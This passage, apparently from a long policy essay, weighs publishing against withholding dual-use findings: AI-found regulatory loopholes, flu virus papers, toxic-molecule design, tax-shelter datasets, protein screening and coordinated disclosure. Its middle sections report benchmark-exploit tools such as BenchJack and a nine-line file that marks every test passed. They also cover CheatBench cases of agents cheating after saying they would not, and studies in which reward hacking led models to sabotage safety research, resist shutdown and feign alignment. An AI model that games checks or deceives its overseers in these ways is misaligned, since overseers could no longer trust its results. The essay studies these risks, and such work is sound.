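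In March 2012 the board changed its mind and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and they feared that an American redaction would damage international cooperation on flu. The minority believed that Fouchier's paper did enable misuse and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data soon.

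The reversal had a practical cause as well. Scientific American reported that Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, told the board that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. The board had to choose between publishing Fouchier's paper in full and not publishing it at all. Several members later said they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. Collins and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's new advice on 20 April, according to The Scientist. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June, as the blog emptywheel noted.

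This episode is weak evidence against redaction in general, though it is sometimes cited as a warning. The board reversed its advice partly because it now thought the papers less dangerous and partly because no system existed for sharing the withheld details. It also kept one restriction, that Fouchier's paper include no further information that would let someone make a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne.

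SocioHack's arrangement is unusual compared with the flu case. NSABB wanted the flu teams to publish their findings and withhold their methods, so that anyone trying to repeat the work would have to solve the technical problems alone. This would have given only partial protection because, as NSABB noted, both teams had used well-known techniques. Liu and colleagues instead publish the method and withhold the strategies it produces. NSABB also intended officials to see the withheld material, but Liu and colleagues announce no arrangement for regulators to see theirs, so withholding the strategies cannot give defenders a head start.

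### Toxic molecules

A case from chemistry is closer to SocioHack because the researchers used AI and withheld its output. A Swiss government laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons about how others might misuse its technology. Its researchers Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins took software that normally steers away from toxic molecules and had it look for them. The software produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The candidates included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than VX.

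Urbina and Ekins made none of the molecules and did not investigate whether anyone could. In 2022 they and two experts on dual-use research described the experiment in a commentary for *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They left out the new molecules and the details of their approach, though the journal's reviewers could see those details. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut details from a version he and his coauthors had already censored. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, he reports that people emailed the company after publication to ask for the molecules. He says the company would never share them.

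Officials received the warning without the molecules. The researchers briefed the White House science office, and Ekins lists invitations from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and a workshop of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and a telephone call from the FBI. This is the best evidence here that researchers can alert policymakers to a danger without sharing the dangerous details. It does not show that the warning improved protection, and in later slides Ekins asked whether publication should "have even happened".

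Sceptics questioned how much danger there was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory often fails in practice, and that regulation could be premature without evidence that the software makes weapons easier to develop. The researchers could not have answered her without doing work they considered unethical. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the threat an "unreasonable spectre", given how many chemical weapons already exist. Likewise, a company that can still use the Texas two-step has little need for an AI to invent a new loophole.

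But keeping the molecules secret may not have reduced the main hazard. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, attributes the danger to how easily such software can be redirected, which does not depend on the particular molecules it produced. The commentary's central message was that redirecting the software is easy, so the researchers could not warn anyone without revealing this. This is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, and SocioHack creates the same kind of hazard.

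The chemists nevertheless withheld more than Liu and colleagues did. Their company had not licensed its software to anyone, and a person with a list of molecules would still have needed skill, equipment and chemicals to synthesise them. Liu and colleagues used a model that anyone can download, published their settings and environments, and studied strategies that may require only a form and a lawyer. Withholding the strategies therefore protects less in their case, though a typical loophole also does much less harm than a nerve agent.

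### What outsiders cannot check

Withholding the strategies makes some of SocioHack's results hard to trust. For instance, the share of strategies that match no known patch depends on an AI grader, which compares each strategy with each known patch. To test the grader, Liu and colleagues had two people judge 100 strategy-patch pairs. The two agreed on 83, a third person settled the rest, and the grader's answer matched the final human answer on 93.

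That is a good result, but the seven mistakes matter for judging novelty. Four of the 50 pairs that the grader rejected were real matches. A strategy counts as new if the grader rejects it against every patch, so this kind of mistake can make an old loophole look new. The other three mistakes were false matches, in which the grader credited strategies that only did what the patch requires. In one case, the patch prohibits pre-ticked consent boxes, and the supposed exploit was to remove them. Readers who could see all the strategies could count how often the grader credited compliance as an exploit.

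Feasibility is even harder to judge from outside. Liu and colleagues compared the grader's matches and the simulator's interpretations of strategies with human judgements, but they report no comparison for the feasibility ratings. A patent lawyer might see in minutes that a plan would fail in court. But lawyers outside the team cannot check the strategies because they are secret, even though Liu and colleagues say that expert verification is necessary.

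When a strategy is printed, outside readers can check how it was graded, as the airline example shows. Liu and colleagues say that this strategy aligns with nine of the ten amendments on their list for that environment. Three of the ten concern back-to-back ticketing, cancelled return flights and visa checks, none of which the strategy mentions. At least two of the nine matches must therefore rest on a generous reading. A vague strategy that gets credit for nine amendments at once could raise the headline figure of 61% considerably. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may give too much credit to broad strategies, but nobody outside the team can tell how often this happened.

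Outsiders can repeat the experiment with the published settings to test whether this kind of training generally leads a model to find loopholes. But the model's output is partly random, so a second run would produce different strategies and could not show whether the grader judged the original ones correctly. The people repeating it would also have a new set of strategies that could serve as playbooks, and would have to decide what to do with them.

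## What can a taxonomy or a benchmark give away?

Liu and colleagues withhold their model's strategies but publish a taxonomy, which classifies loopholes by how they work, and a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Neither contains instructions for exploiting a real institution, but someone could use the taxonomy's categories to decide where to look for loopholes, or train a model on the benchmark's tasks.

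### The ten types

Liu and colleagues took the ten types behind their invented regulations from older research on bureaucracy, short-termism and Goodhart's law. The table summarises how each type works and gives an estimate of how useful it is to someone drafting a rule and to someone looking for a way round it.

| Type | How it works | Help to a drafter | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting loophole | People raise the number the rule counts without doing better work | Ask how the count could rise on its own | High: the rule says what it counts |
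| State-transition exploit | A rule rewards solving a problem, so people create the problem first | Follow cases after they close | Moderate: requires control over the cases |
| Eligibility exploit | Benefits depend on a label, so people change their label | Ask who could acquire the label, and how often | High: the definitions are public |
| Local reward loop | Everyone meets their own target while the whole system gets worse | Measure the overall result too | Low: it is a side effect |
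| Rule inconsistency exploit | Several sets of rules exist, and people choose the one that suits them | Compare neighbouring rules | High: anyone can compare the texts |
| Ambiguity exploit | People read a vague term in their own favour | Define the term | Moderate: a court may disagree |
| Temporal exploit | People take the gain now and leave the cost for later | Pay part of the reward later | Low: managers already know it |
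| Boundary case exploit | People stay just on the favourable side of a threshold | Phase the benefit in gradually | High: the text states the threshold |
| Observation gap | People polish what the inspector sees and change nothing else | Vary what inspectors check | Moderate: requires knowing the checks |
| Collusion exploit | People whom the rule treats as independent work together | Ask what a group could do | Moderate: requires reliable partners |

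The list probably helps drafters more than attackers. A drafter has to think of every gap, so even an obvious reminder is useful. An attacker needs only one gap, and may be a tax adviser who has known these methods for years. Attackers gain most from the types that point to a particular place in a text, such as a threshold or a definition.

The types are also coarse. The repeated 30-month delays under the Hatch–Waxman Act fit none of them well, because the flaw was that nothing limited how often a company could trigger the delay. The types describe the loopholes that Liu and colleagues planted in their invented regulations, so a legislator cannot learn from the list which kinds the model found most often in real regulations.

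### How a category directs a search

GPT-5.1 drafted a regulation containing a given type of loophole from only the type's name, one example and a setting. Finding such a loophole in an existing text is harder, but two audits suggest that categories help with this too.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer requests under the written policies of an invented airline and an invented shop. Cao asked four questions about each clause: whether it covers the situation, whether it settles borderline cases, whether it combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it assumes something unstated. Cao found 17 loopholes from the text alone, 15 of them in the airline's policy. For example, the airline lets customers upgrade a basic economy ticket and lets holders of better tickets change their flights, but its policy doesn't say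 whether a customer may upgrade and then change flights.

Five of the 17 loopholes, all in the airline's policy, affected tasks on which agents failed. The shop's two loopholes had no effect because its ordering software rejected the disputed actions, whatever the policy said. An attacker who knows about a gap in the wording may gain nothing if the institution enforces its rule automatically. But many rules are too complicated to enforce that way, and Cao suggests this is why the airline was more exposed.

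Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game*, studied known cases of models cheating on benchmarks and sorted the underlying flaws into eight types, such as leaving the answers where the model can read them or running the model's code alongside the grader. Their tool, BenchJack, gives this list to a coding agent, which works out how a benchmark scores answers, checks it for each type of flaw, and writes a working exploit. On ten popular benchmarks it reported 219 flaws, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software problems, the exploit was a nine-line file that marked every test as passed.

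The main experiments do not include a run without the list, so a capable agent might have found many of these flaws anyway. Someone could easily write a similar prompt with SocioHack's ten types and a statute, but the results would be harder to use. BenchJack can run an exploit and get the score immediately, but no such test exists for a legal loophole.

### Benchmarks as training environments

A benchmark with automatic scoring supplies the tasks and the score that reinforcement learning needs. Liu and colleagues built SocioHack for training from the start, and what their model learned from the historical regulations carried over to the invented ones.

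A benchmark designed only for measurement can also train a model. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents cheat when honest work is difficult. Each assignment implies or states that the agent should do the work itself, and most contain clues that lead to a shortcut. In one, an agent must design a protein for a manager who is assessing its skill, and an old log file shows where a colleague saved designs that passed. After seven rejected designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next step.

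The overall cheating scores of nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions reduced GPT-6 Astra's score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%.

Some of these tasks would directly teach an agent to cheat if a developer used their built-in checkers as the reward, because honest work would go unrewarded. The protein checker accepts only the colleague's planted sequences. In another task, agents count the jigsaw pieces in a picture, and the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a false number hidden in the files.

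A developer could instead use Phan and colleagues' separate cheating judgement to reward the agent for leaving the planted files alone. But the agent might learn only to recognise this kind of trap. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted".

### What a patch reveals

SocioHack's answer key lists patches for each environment, and a patch reveals the gap it closes. Software attackers learn from security updates in the same way, comparing a program before and after an update to work out what was wrong with it. They can then attack computers that have not installed the update. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) automated this process in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* and produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from their updates.

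A legal patch usually gives attackers less, because a new law applies to everyone it covers from the day it takes effect. People may still be able to use a loophole between the announcement and that day, so finance ministries often make anti-avoidance rules apply from the announcement date. An amendment can also draw attention to the same wording elsewhere, as when one US state closes a gap in a law that other states have copied.

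The patches in SocioHack's historical answer key were already public, so collecting them mostly saves an attacker time. But some of the patches, like the airlines' rules against hidden-city ticketing, never closed the loophole.

A narrow patch can also show an attacker what its author overlooked. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, and the original exploits then almost always failed. But when they ran BenchJack on the patched versions, only four of the patches cut its success rate by more than half. In SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, the patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size. BenchJack padded its files past that size and still passed 79 of 88 tasks. Patches worked best where the agent could not tamper with what the grader read.

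Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their model for 100 rounds. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, it kept the same basic exploits and adapted them to the wording of each new constraint. People write narrow patches too. In a later version of the benchmark that Cao audited, the maintainers revised all seven affected airline tasks but left the ambiguous policy unchanged. Two of the revised tasks now give opposite answers to the question about upgrading a ticket and then changing the flight.

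A patch that removes the underlying mechanism is therefore safer to publish than one that bans a particular way of using it.

### What other researchers released

Wang and colleagues released BenchJack's source code and prompts. Their paper includes code for several exploits and explains how BenchJack got past the patches. They acknowledge that people could use the tool to inflate their scores on public leaderboards, or to look for security flaws in the computers that run the benchmarks. They respond that benchmark designers should use it first and fix what it finds.

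This argument is good when designers can fix the benchmark. Repeated patching brought BenchJack's success rate to zero on two such benchmarks within three rounds. The argument is weaker when the agent and the grader share an environment, because Wang and colleagues say these benchmarks need a redesign, and the published exploits may keep working until then. The usual harm is a misleading score, but one flaw they describe in AgentBench could let an agent take over the host computer.

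Cao published the full list of policy loopholes, reasoning that they come from a synthetic benchmark and that the recommended remedy, clearer policies, would remove them. The benchmark's airline is invented, but its policy has basic economy fares and cabin upgrades like those of real airlines, so a traveller could try the same loopholes on a real airline. The traveller could gain at most a changed flight or some compensation, so the list is much less worrying than one drawn from tax law.

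Phan and colleagues released CheatBench publicly and printed representative prompts and the criteria for cheating. They want to encourage more research on the problem and give developers a way to measure progress. Publishing this much makes their results easier to check, but it also means later models could be trained on the test.

### When the test becomes training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, which can include published test questions. A model may then repeat an answer it has seen, so its score no longer measures its ability. Researchers call this contamination. One part of NetArena, a benchmark for managing computer networks, is especially vulnerable because, as Wang and colleagues found, its public code repository contains all 5,000 questions with their answers.

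SocioHack's invented loopholes were new, but later models may learn them now that the environments are available. Researchers who tested models on tax avoidance held back 31 strategies, partly to keep later models from learning them.

A model may only need to recognise CheatBench as a test to pass it. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated in 75% of the episodes in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, compared with 62% of the others, so suspicion evidently doesn't stop agents from cheating. But an agent often has to find the bait before it can suspect a trap, and finding the bait also gives it more chance to cheat. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had learned the traps in advance.

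### Misbehaviour learned from exploitation

Examples of exploitation may also teach a model to exploit. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of harmless reward hacking in small tasks such as writing poems and simple programs. The models then exploited new tasks. One of them, GPT-4.1, also misbehaved in ways unrelated to the examples, such as encouraging users to poison their husbands and trying to avoid being shut down.

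MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They mixed invented documents about reward hacking into a model's training text, where they made up 1% of the total, and then trained the model on exploitable programming tasks that Anthropic had used for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model learned to cheat on the tasks and also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. Telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, and Anthropic now uses this technique in training Claude.

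In an August 2026 follow-up, Qi and colleagues trained agents on deliberately vulnerable tasks. Phan and colleagues report that in simulated tests, these agents attacked third parties' systems to get a higher reward. Anthropic said in its September 2026 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

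In all three experiments, researchers trained the model to exploit something, which is very different from letting it read a taxonomy. Even the invented documents made up 1% of the added training text, far more than a single paper's share of a modern model's training data. A list of ten loophole types is therefore unlikely to change a model's behaviour much. Thousands of worked examples could change it more, and the greatest risk comes from an environment that rewards exploitation, if someone trains a model in it. But developers already have many flawed tasks of their own. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models increasingly cheat on tests.

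It is also unclear whether training on legal loopholes would cause the same wider misbehaviour, and Liu and colleagues do not report testing their trained model for it. If permission to hack prevents the misbehaviour from spreading, it may spread because the model learns to do things it has reason to think are forbidden. SocioHack rewards strategies that comply with the written rules, so the effect might be weaker there. Giving the model standard safety tests before and after SocioHack training could settle this with fairly little effort.

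### Canary strings, private tests and withheld models

A canary string is a unique series of random characters that researchers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can use it to find and remove those files from their training data, and can test whether a model has seen them by asking it to reproduce the string. Adding the string takes almost no effort, but the method works only if developers cooperate, and it fails when someone copies the text without the string. It cannot stop anyone who wants to train on the tasks, and may help them find the files.

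Keeping part of a benchmark private protects it better against contamination and deliberate training, but somebody has to run the private tests, and outsiders have to trust the results. Phan and colleagues mention neither a canary string nor a private set. Wang and colleagues suggest generating new questions for NetArena from private templates. SocioHack's designers could do much the same with new invented regulations, though people would still have to check them.

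Liu and colleagues withhold the trained model's parameters from their release. This denies other people a ready-made tool for finding loopholes and avoids spreading any bad behavior the model learned. But the protection is modest, because repeating the training is cheap. Withholding the parameters would matter much more if a developer had trained one of the strongest models on hundreds of laws, because few others could afford to do the same.

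## Who should be told about a loophole, and who should get the withheld material?

Liu and colleagues announce no plan to show their withheld strategies to anyone, including the legislators and regulators who could act on them. By contrast, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, wrote out 36 strategies involving American tax law, published five, and gave all 36 to researchers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. They offer the other 31 to outside researchers who want to fight tax avoidance and sign a data use agreement.

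### What Shelter Check contains

The 36 strategies make up a dataset called Shelter Check, and all of them were already known. Of these, 29 came from the IRS's published list of abusive schemes, called listed transactions. The rest came from court decisions, an IRS news release and two well-publicised drafting mistakes in the 2017 tax act. These sources explain roughly how each scheme works, but too vaguely for a reader to carry it out.

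Each file from Blair-Stanek and colleagues sets out the taxpayer's circumstances and goals, the relevant passages of law, the steps, and a legal argument that the steps work. One strategy took a tax specialist at least nine hours, and many such specialists charge more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate, recreating the 31 withheld files would take about 280 hours and cost more than a quarter of a million dollars. Withholding these files therefore protects much more than it does in SocioHack, where anyone can generate new strategies for tens of dollars.

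The files would still be of limited use to someone who only wanted to copy a scheme, because the IRS knows about all the schemes and a taxpayer who uses a listed transaction must report it or face penalties. A tax adviser building an AI system would gain more, because worked examples are useful for training and testing. Blair-Stanek and colleagues give this as one reason for withholding the files.

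The public sources are vague, which seems to have hindered AI models too. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues removed one step from a strategy and asked leading models from mid-2025 to fill it in, even the best got it right only slightly more than half the time, although the sources were almost certainly in the models' training data. Today's models would probably do better.

### The strategy they published

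Blair-Stanek and colleagues also asked two models from 2024 to devise whole strategies from the legal texts, the circumstances and the goals. A tax expert gave the top grade to 11 of 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new, since a thorough search of court decisions and IRS documents found no trace of it. The paper diagrams this strategy on its first page and explains each step, and the team posted the model's full answer online with a legal analysis.

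They therefore withheld 31 schemes that the IRS already knew about and published the one that it apparently did not. Without publication, readers could not check the paper's most striking result, that a model had invented a tax strategy. Publication also informs the IRS, and a scheme is worth less once the authorities know of it, which is partly why advisers guard their tax planning closely. Few people could use this scheme, since it requires a specialised investment fund and cooperating investors. It also might not work, since the expert judged it only against the legal texts supplied to the model and some other rule could defeat it.

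All this suggests that the harm was small, but not that the details had to come out at once. Blair-Stanek and colleagues do not say that they told the IRS about the new strategy before publishing it, or that anyone has since closed the gap. They could have sent it to the IRS and the Treasury, asked two independent tax lawyers to confirm in confidence that it was new, and published the steps later, since none of their other results depends on them. Advisers to wealthy taxpayers are best placed to use the strategy, and the team meant to keep the other 31 strategies from them.

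### A duty to report what AI finds

The same researchers had foreseen this kind of discovery three years earlier. In *Shelter Check*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022) proposed software that would look for tax strategies in the text of the law. Officials could use it to check a new law, regulation or ruling before it took effect, or to search the law already in force. Checking a draft takes far less computation. If there are 100,000 legal texts and each strategy combines two of them, checking a new text requires 100,000 comparisons, while searching the existing law requires about five billion.

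Checking drafts also mostly avoids the problem of who to tell about a flaw, because nobody can use it yet. In 1974 the IRS issued a ruling that seemed unfavourable to taxpayers. The accounting firm PwC later combined it with another provision to bring foreign profits into the United States untaxed, and the IRS revoked the ruling in 2006 after the scheme became known. Checking the draft might have caught the combination 32 years earlier.

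Blair-Stanek and colleagues worried that a large accounting or law firm would build such software first and use it quietly for its best clients. They proposed requiring taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers found with AI tools "not available to the general public". This would fit US law, which already requires taxpayers to report some transactions because of how an adviser sold them, for example when the adviser demanded secrecy or promised to refund part of the fee if the IRS won.

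The exemption for public tools no longer works well. It was meant to spare people who use a spreadsheet or a legal search engine, but o1-preview was open to the public when it produced the new strategy, so a taxpayer who used it to find that strategy would not have had to report it. A firm that privately trained an open-weight model would have to report its discoveries, while a rival that put the same question to a public chatbot would not. The IRS would also struggle to find out how an adviser had found an idea.

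Existing disclosure duties avoid this difficulty because they depend on the features of a scheme and how advisers sell it.

| Duty | Who usually reports | Deadline | Typical triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reportable transactions | Taxpayers and their main advisers | Taxpayers: with the tax return. Advisers: a month after the end of the quarter | A scheme on the IRS list, secrecy, refundable fees, large losses |
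| UK Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes, since 2004 | The promoter | Five working days after offering the scheme | Secrecy, premium fees, standardised products |
| EU directive known as DAC6, adopted in 2018 | The adviser | 30 days after offering or starting the scheme | Cross-border schemes with secrecy, success fees or standardised documents |

Many AI-found strategies would already have to be reported under these rules, since an adviser with a valuable discovery is likely to demand secrecy or a high fee. The British deadline gives the earliest warning, while an American taxpayer who uses a scheme in January may not have to report it for more than a year. Shortening that delay would probably do more good than creating a separate category for AI.

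All three duties apply to people who sell or use a scheme. A researcher or firm that discovers one but doesn't sell or use it doesn't have to tell anyone.

### Telling the people who can fix it

The custom among security researchers is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainer, and the two agree on a publication date, often 90 days away. The maintainer writes and tests a patch in secret, then releases it to every user at once. The deadline matters because a company may otherwise put off an expensive repair.

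This procedure fits law less well. A legislature usually debates a repair in public, so the bill can reveal the gap months before closing it. The finder may also have trouble choosing whom to tell. The IRS researchers who received Shelter Check cannot amend the tax code, and their agency can close only some gaps by itself. It can revoke one of its own rulings, as it did in 2006. It can also add a scheme to its list, which forces users to identify themselves but leaves the gap open. Listing a scheme has become slower since 2022, when a federal appeals court set aside one listing because the IRS had not first invited public comment.

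A deadline also puts less pressure on a legislature than on a software company. A company that ignores a warning may lose customers, but when a tax loophole becomes public, the treasury and other taxpayers bear the cost. In Australia, three official inquiries publicly described the defects in the citizenship rule for members of parliament, but the rule did not change.

Commey derives a formula for the chance that giving selected defenders early access to an AI model achieves its purpose. The formula also works for a private warning about a loophole. Suppose repairs take 1/μ years on average, adversaries independently find the loophole at a rate of λ per year, and the researcher publishes it after τ years. The warning succeeds if the repair comes before both rediscovery and publication.

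The chance that the repair arrives in a very short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that no adversary has found the loophole by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to τ gives

chance of success = ∫ μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that repair would come before rediscovery if the researcher never published. The part in brackets is the chance that repair or rediscovery happens before the publication date.

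The table uses Commey's illustrative rate of λ = 0.95 a year. The repair times are also illustrative and do not come from data on real institutions.

| Average repair time | Publish after 90 days | Publish after two years | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| Six months | 35% | 68% | 68% |
| Two years | 10% | 33% | 34% |

A 90-day deadline suits a repair that takes a month but is nearly useless for one that takes two years. Waiting longer helps, but even if the loophole is never disclosed, the institution with the two-year repair has only about a one in three chance of finishing in time, because somebody else will probably find the loophole first. Publishing the method lowers the chances further. If it raises the rate at which adversaries find the loophole to 4.95 a year, as in the earlier example of a group that can rebuild SocioHack in three months, the chance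 of finishing in time under a 90-day deadline falls to 70% for the one-month repair and 7% for the two-year repair.

The formula overstates the chance that a slow institution will finish a repair before the deadline, because it assumes that a repair is as likely to arrive on the first day as on any later day. A parliament that always needed exactly two years would never meet a 90-day deadline. Commey's calculation also leaves out repairs that fail and leaks by the people who receive the warning.

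### An easy case and a hard one

A private warning works best when one team can act on it alone. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures meant to resist forgery even by quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview helped to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement thanked HAWK's designers for helping to verify the result, so they evidently knew about it before publication. Checking was the slow part and took two Anthropic researchers nearly a month.

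By 5 August the designers had withdrawn HAWK from the standards process. The Russian magazine Хакер reported in *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026) that the obvious repair, doubling the scheme's parameters, would have made it uncompetitive. Withdrawal was possible because one team controlled the design and no working system relied on it. The closest legal equivalent is a flaw in a bill that parliament has not yet passed.

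A flaw in a programming language that many websites already use would be much harder to handle. The language's maintainers could write a fix, but each website's operator would have to install it. If the flaw became known too early, attackers could strike before most operators had installed the fix, and cautious sites might have to limit access until they were safe.

A legal repair doesn't need this second step, but it is harder to prepare in secret. If 20 people need to know about a loophole during the repair, and each independently has a 2% chance of revealing it, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^20, or about a third. Many more people than that normally handle a tax bill.

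In tax, a rough equivalent to limiting access is making a new rule apply from the day a minister announces it. If a scheme leaks, such an announcement removes most of the reason to rush into it, so researchers who warn a tax authority should ask whether it has an announcement ready.

### Rules that close many loopholes at once

A private warning matters less if the law already covers loopholes that nobody has found. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel the benefit of a scheme that follows the wording of tax law but defeats its purpose. Canada, Australia and the UK have one, and a 2016 EU directive requires one for company tax in every member state. The US has a narrower version, the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Under it, the authorities can deny the tax benefit of a transaction that lacks a real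 economic effect or a substantial purpose apart from tax. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction.

Such rules, because they are based on purpose, also cover reworded exploits that a narrow patch would miss. In SocioHack's longer runs, the model kept some of its exploits and reworded them to satisfy each new constraint. Purpose-based rules also take away the gain from an exploit, unlike an instruction to respect a rule's intention, which made almost no difference when METR tried it with o3. Researchers could test such a rule in a simulation by cancelling the reward for any strategy that a separate grader judged contrary to the regulation's purpose, although the model might then learn to mislead the grader.

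In practice the protection is incomplete. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe business owners who combined a tax-free retirement account with an old tax exemption for export companies. The IRS argued that the arrangement's substance should override its form. In 2017 a federal appeals court sided with the taxpayers because Congress had explicitly enacted both provisions, so only Congress could close such a gap.

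A general rule also has no effect until the authorities notice a scheme. Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out that many strategies are sound enough to avoid penalties but would fail in court, and that taxpayers who use them hope to escape an audit. Researchers should therefore report a promising strategy even if a general rule would probably defeat it.

Under general anti-abuse rules, honest taxpayers cannot always tell in advance what an official will think abusive. The UK limits this uncertainty by applying its rule only to schemes that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and by requiring the tax authority to consult an independent panel. Outside tax, general rules cover loopholes less consistently. Antitrust law can be used against drug companies that pay competitors to stay off the market, but no general principle could have protected the Australian politicians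 from the wording of their constitution.

### Sharing dangerous data about proteins

Biologists have gone furthest in sharing withheld material with selected people. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) used freely available AI software to redesign hazardous proteins. Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders for such proteins, but their software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. None of the sequences was made in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would be toxic, as The Tech (2025) noted.

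According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked with the companies in confidence for ten months and delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted improved software. Conditions were good for coordinated disclosure, since only a few suppliers had to change their screening and all of them wanted to. Publishing the research was harder. The Tech reported that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

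The journal eventually accepted tiered access, which gives different groups different amounts of material. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the sensitive data and code, sorted by how dangerous they are. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy. Microsoft says the arrangement provides for releasing material once the risk subsides and for a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the programme running.

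Researchers have already used the restricted data for more defensive work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a buyer could evade the improved software by ordering a redesigned protein's DNA in short pieces. Two of the four programs reliably caught pieces as short as 50 DNA letters, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. But much of the original team carried out this study, so it does not show how well the system serves outsiders. Some of the researchers work for IBBIS, so a critic who wants the data must apply to an organisation that helped produce the findings.

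### Who decides what to withhold

At IBBIS, a committee reviews each applicant. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes another committee for the earlier decision of whether to restrict the material at all. Researchers would choose among full publication, publication with parts removed, sharing with vetted outsiders, and delayed release. SocioHack roughly matches publication with parts removed, while Shelter Check shares its files with vetted outsiders.

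Any restriction would need approval from a committee that included at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would record who might misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, what could reduce it, which level of release the committee chose, and when it would reconsider. A public log would list the members and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would have to be new.

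Shelter Check would benefit from much of this. Blair-Stanek and colleagues ask applicants to write to one author, do not define a "qualified" researcher beyond the aim of fighting avoidance, and set no date or condition for releasing the rest. But Navaie's committee meets only when researchers want to withhold something, so the study's riskiest choice, publishing the new strategy, would not have needed approval. A committee for loophole research should also review full publication, at least when a strategy might work against a current rule.

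*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the weight given to a safety claim should depend on who can see the evidence. The proposal covers papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that claim a powerful model is safe enough. If the evidence is public, the claim has its full ordinary weight. If only a confidential panel can see the evidence, the claim has strong but qualified support. If no outsider can see it, the claim may appear as context but cannot support the paper's main conclusion.

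SocioHack makes a different kind of claim, but the principle suits it. The 12.8% of historical strategies that matched no known patch would count only as context until outside lawyers had examined them in confidence. Liu and colleagues could arrange this review without publishing any of the strategies, and it would answer the main doubt about whether those loopholes are real.

Finding the examiners would be difficult. Vishwarupe and colleagues want panels of five to seven people, drawn from government AI safety institutes and academics without ties to the companies. Members would serve fixed terms and could not judge anyone they had worked with in the past five years. The trial would cover at most five papers per conference cycle. The proposed hosts specialise in AI, so a panel on loopholes would also need tax or patent lawyers.

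### Who gets in

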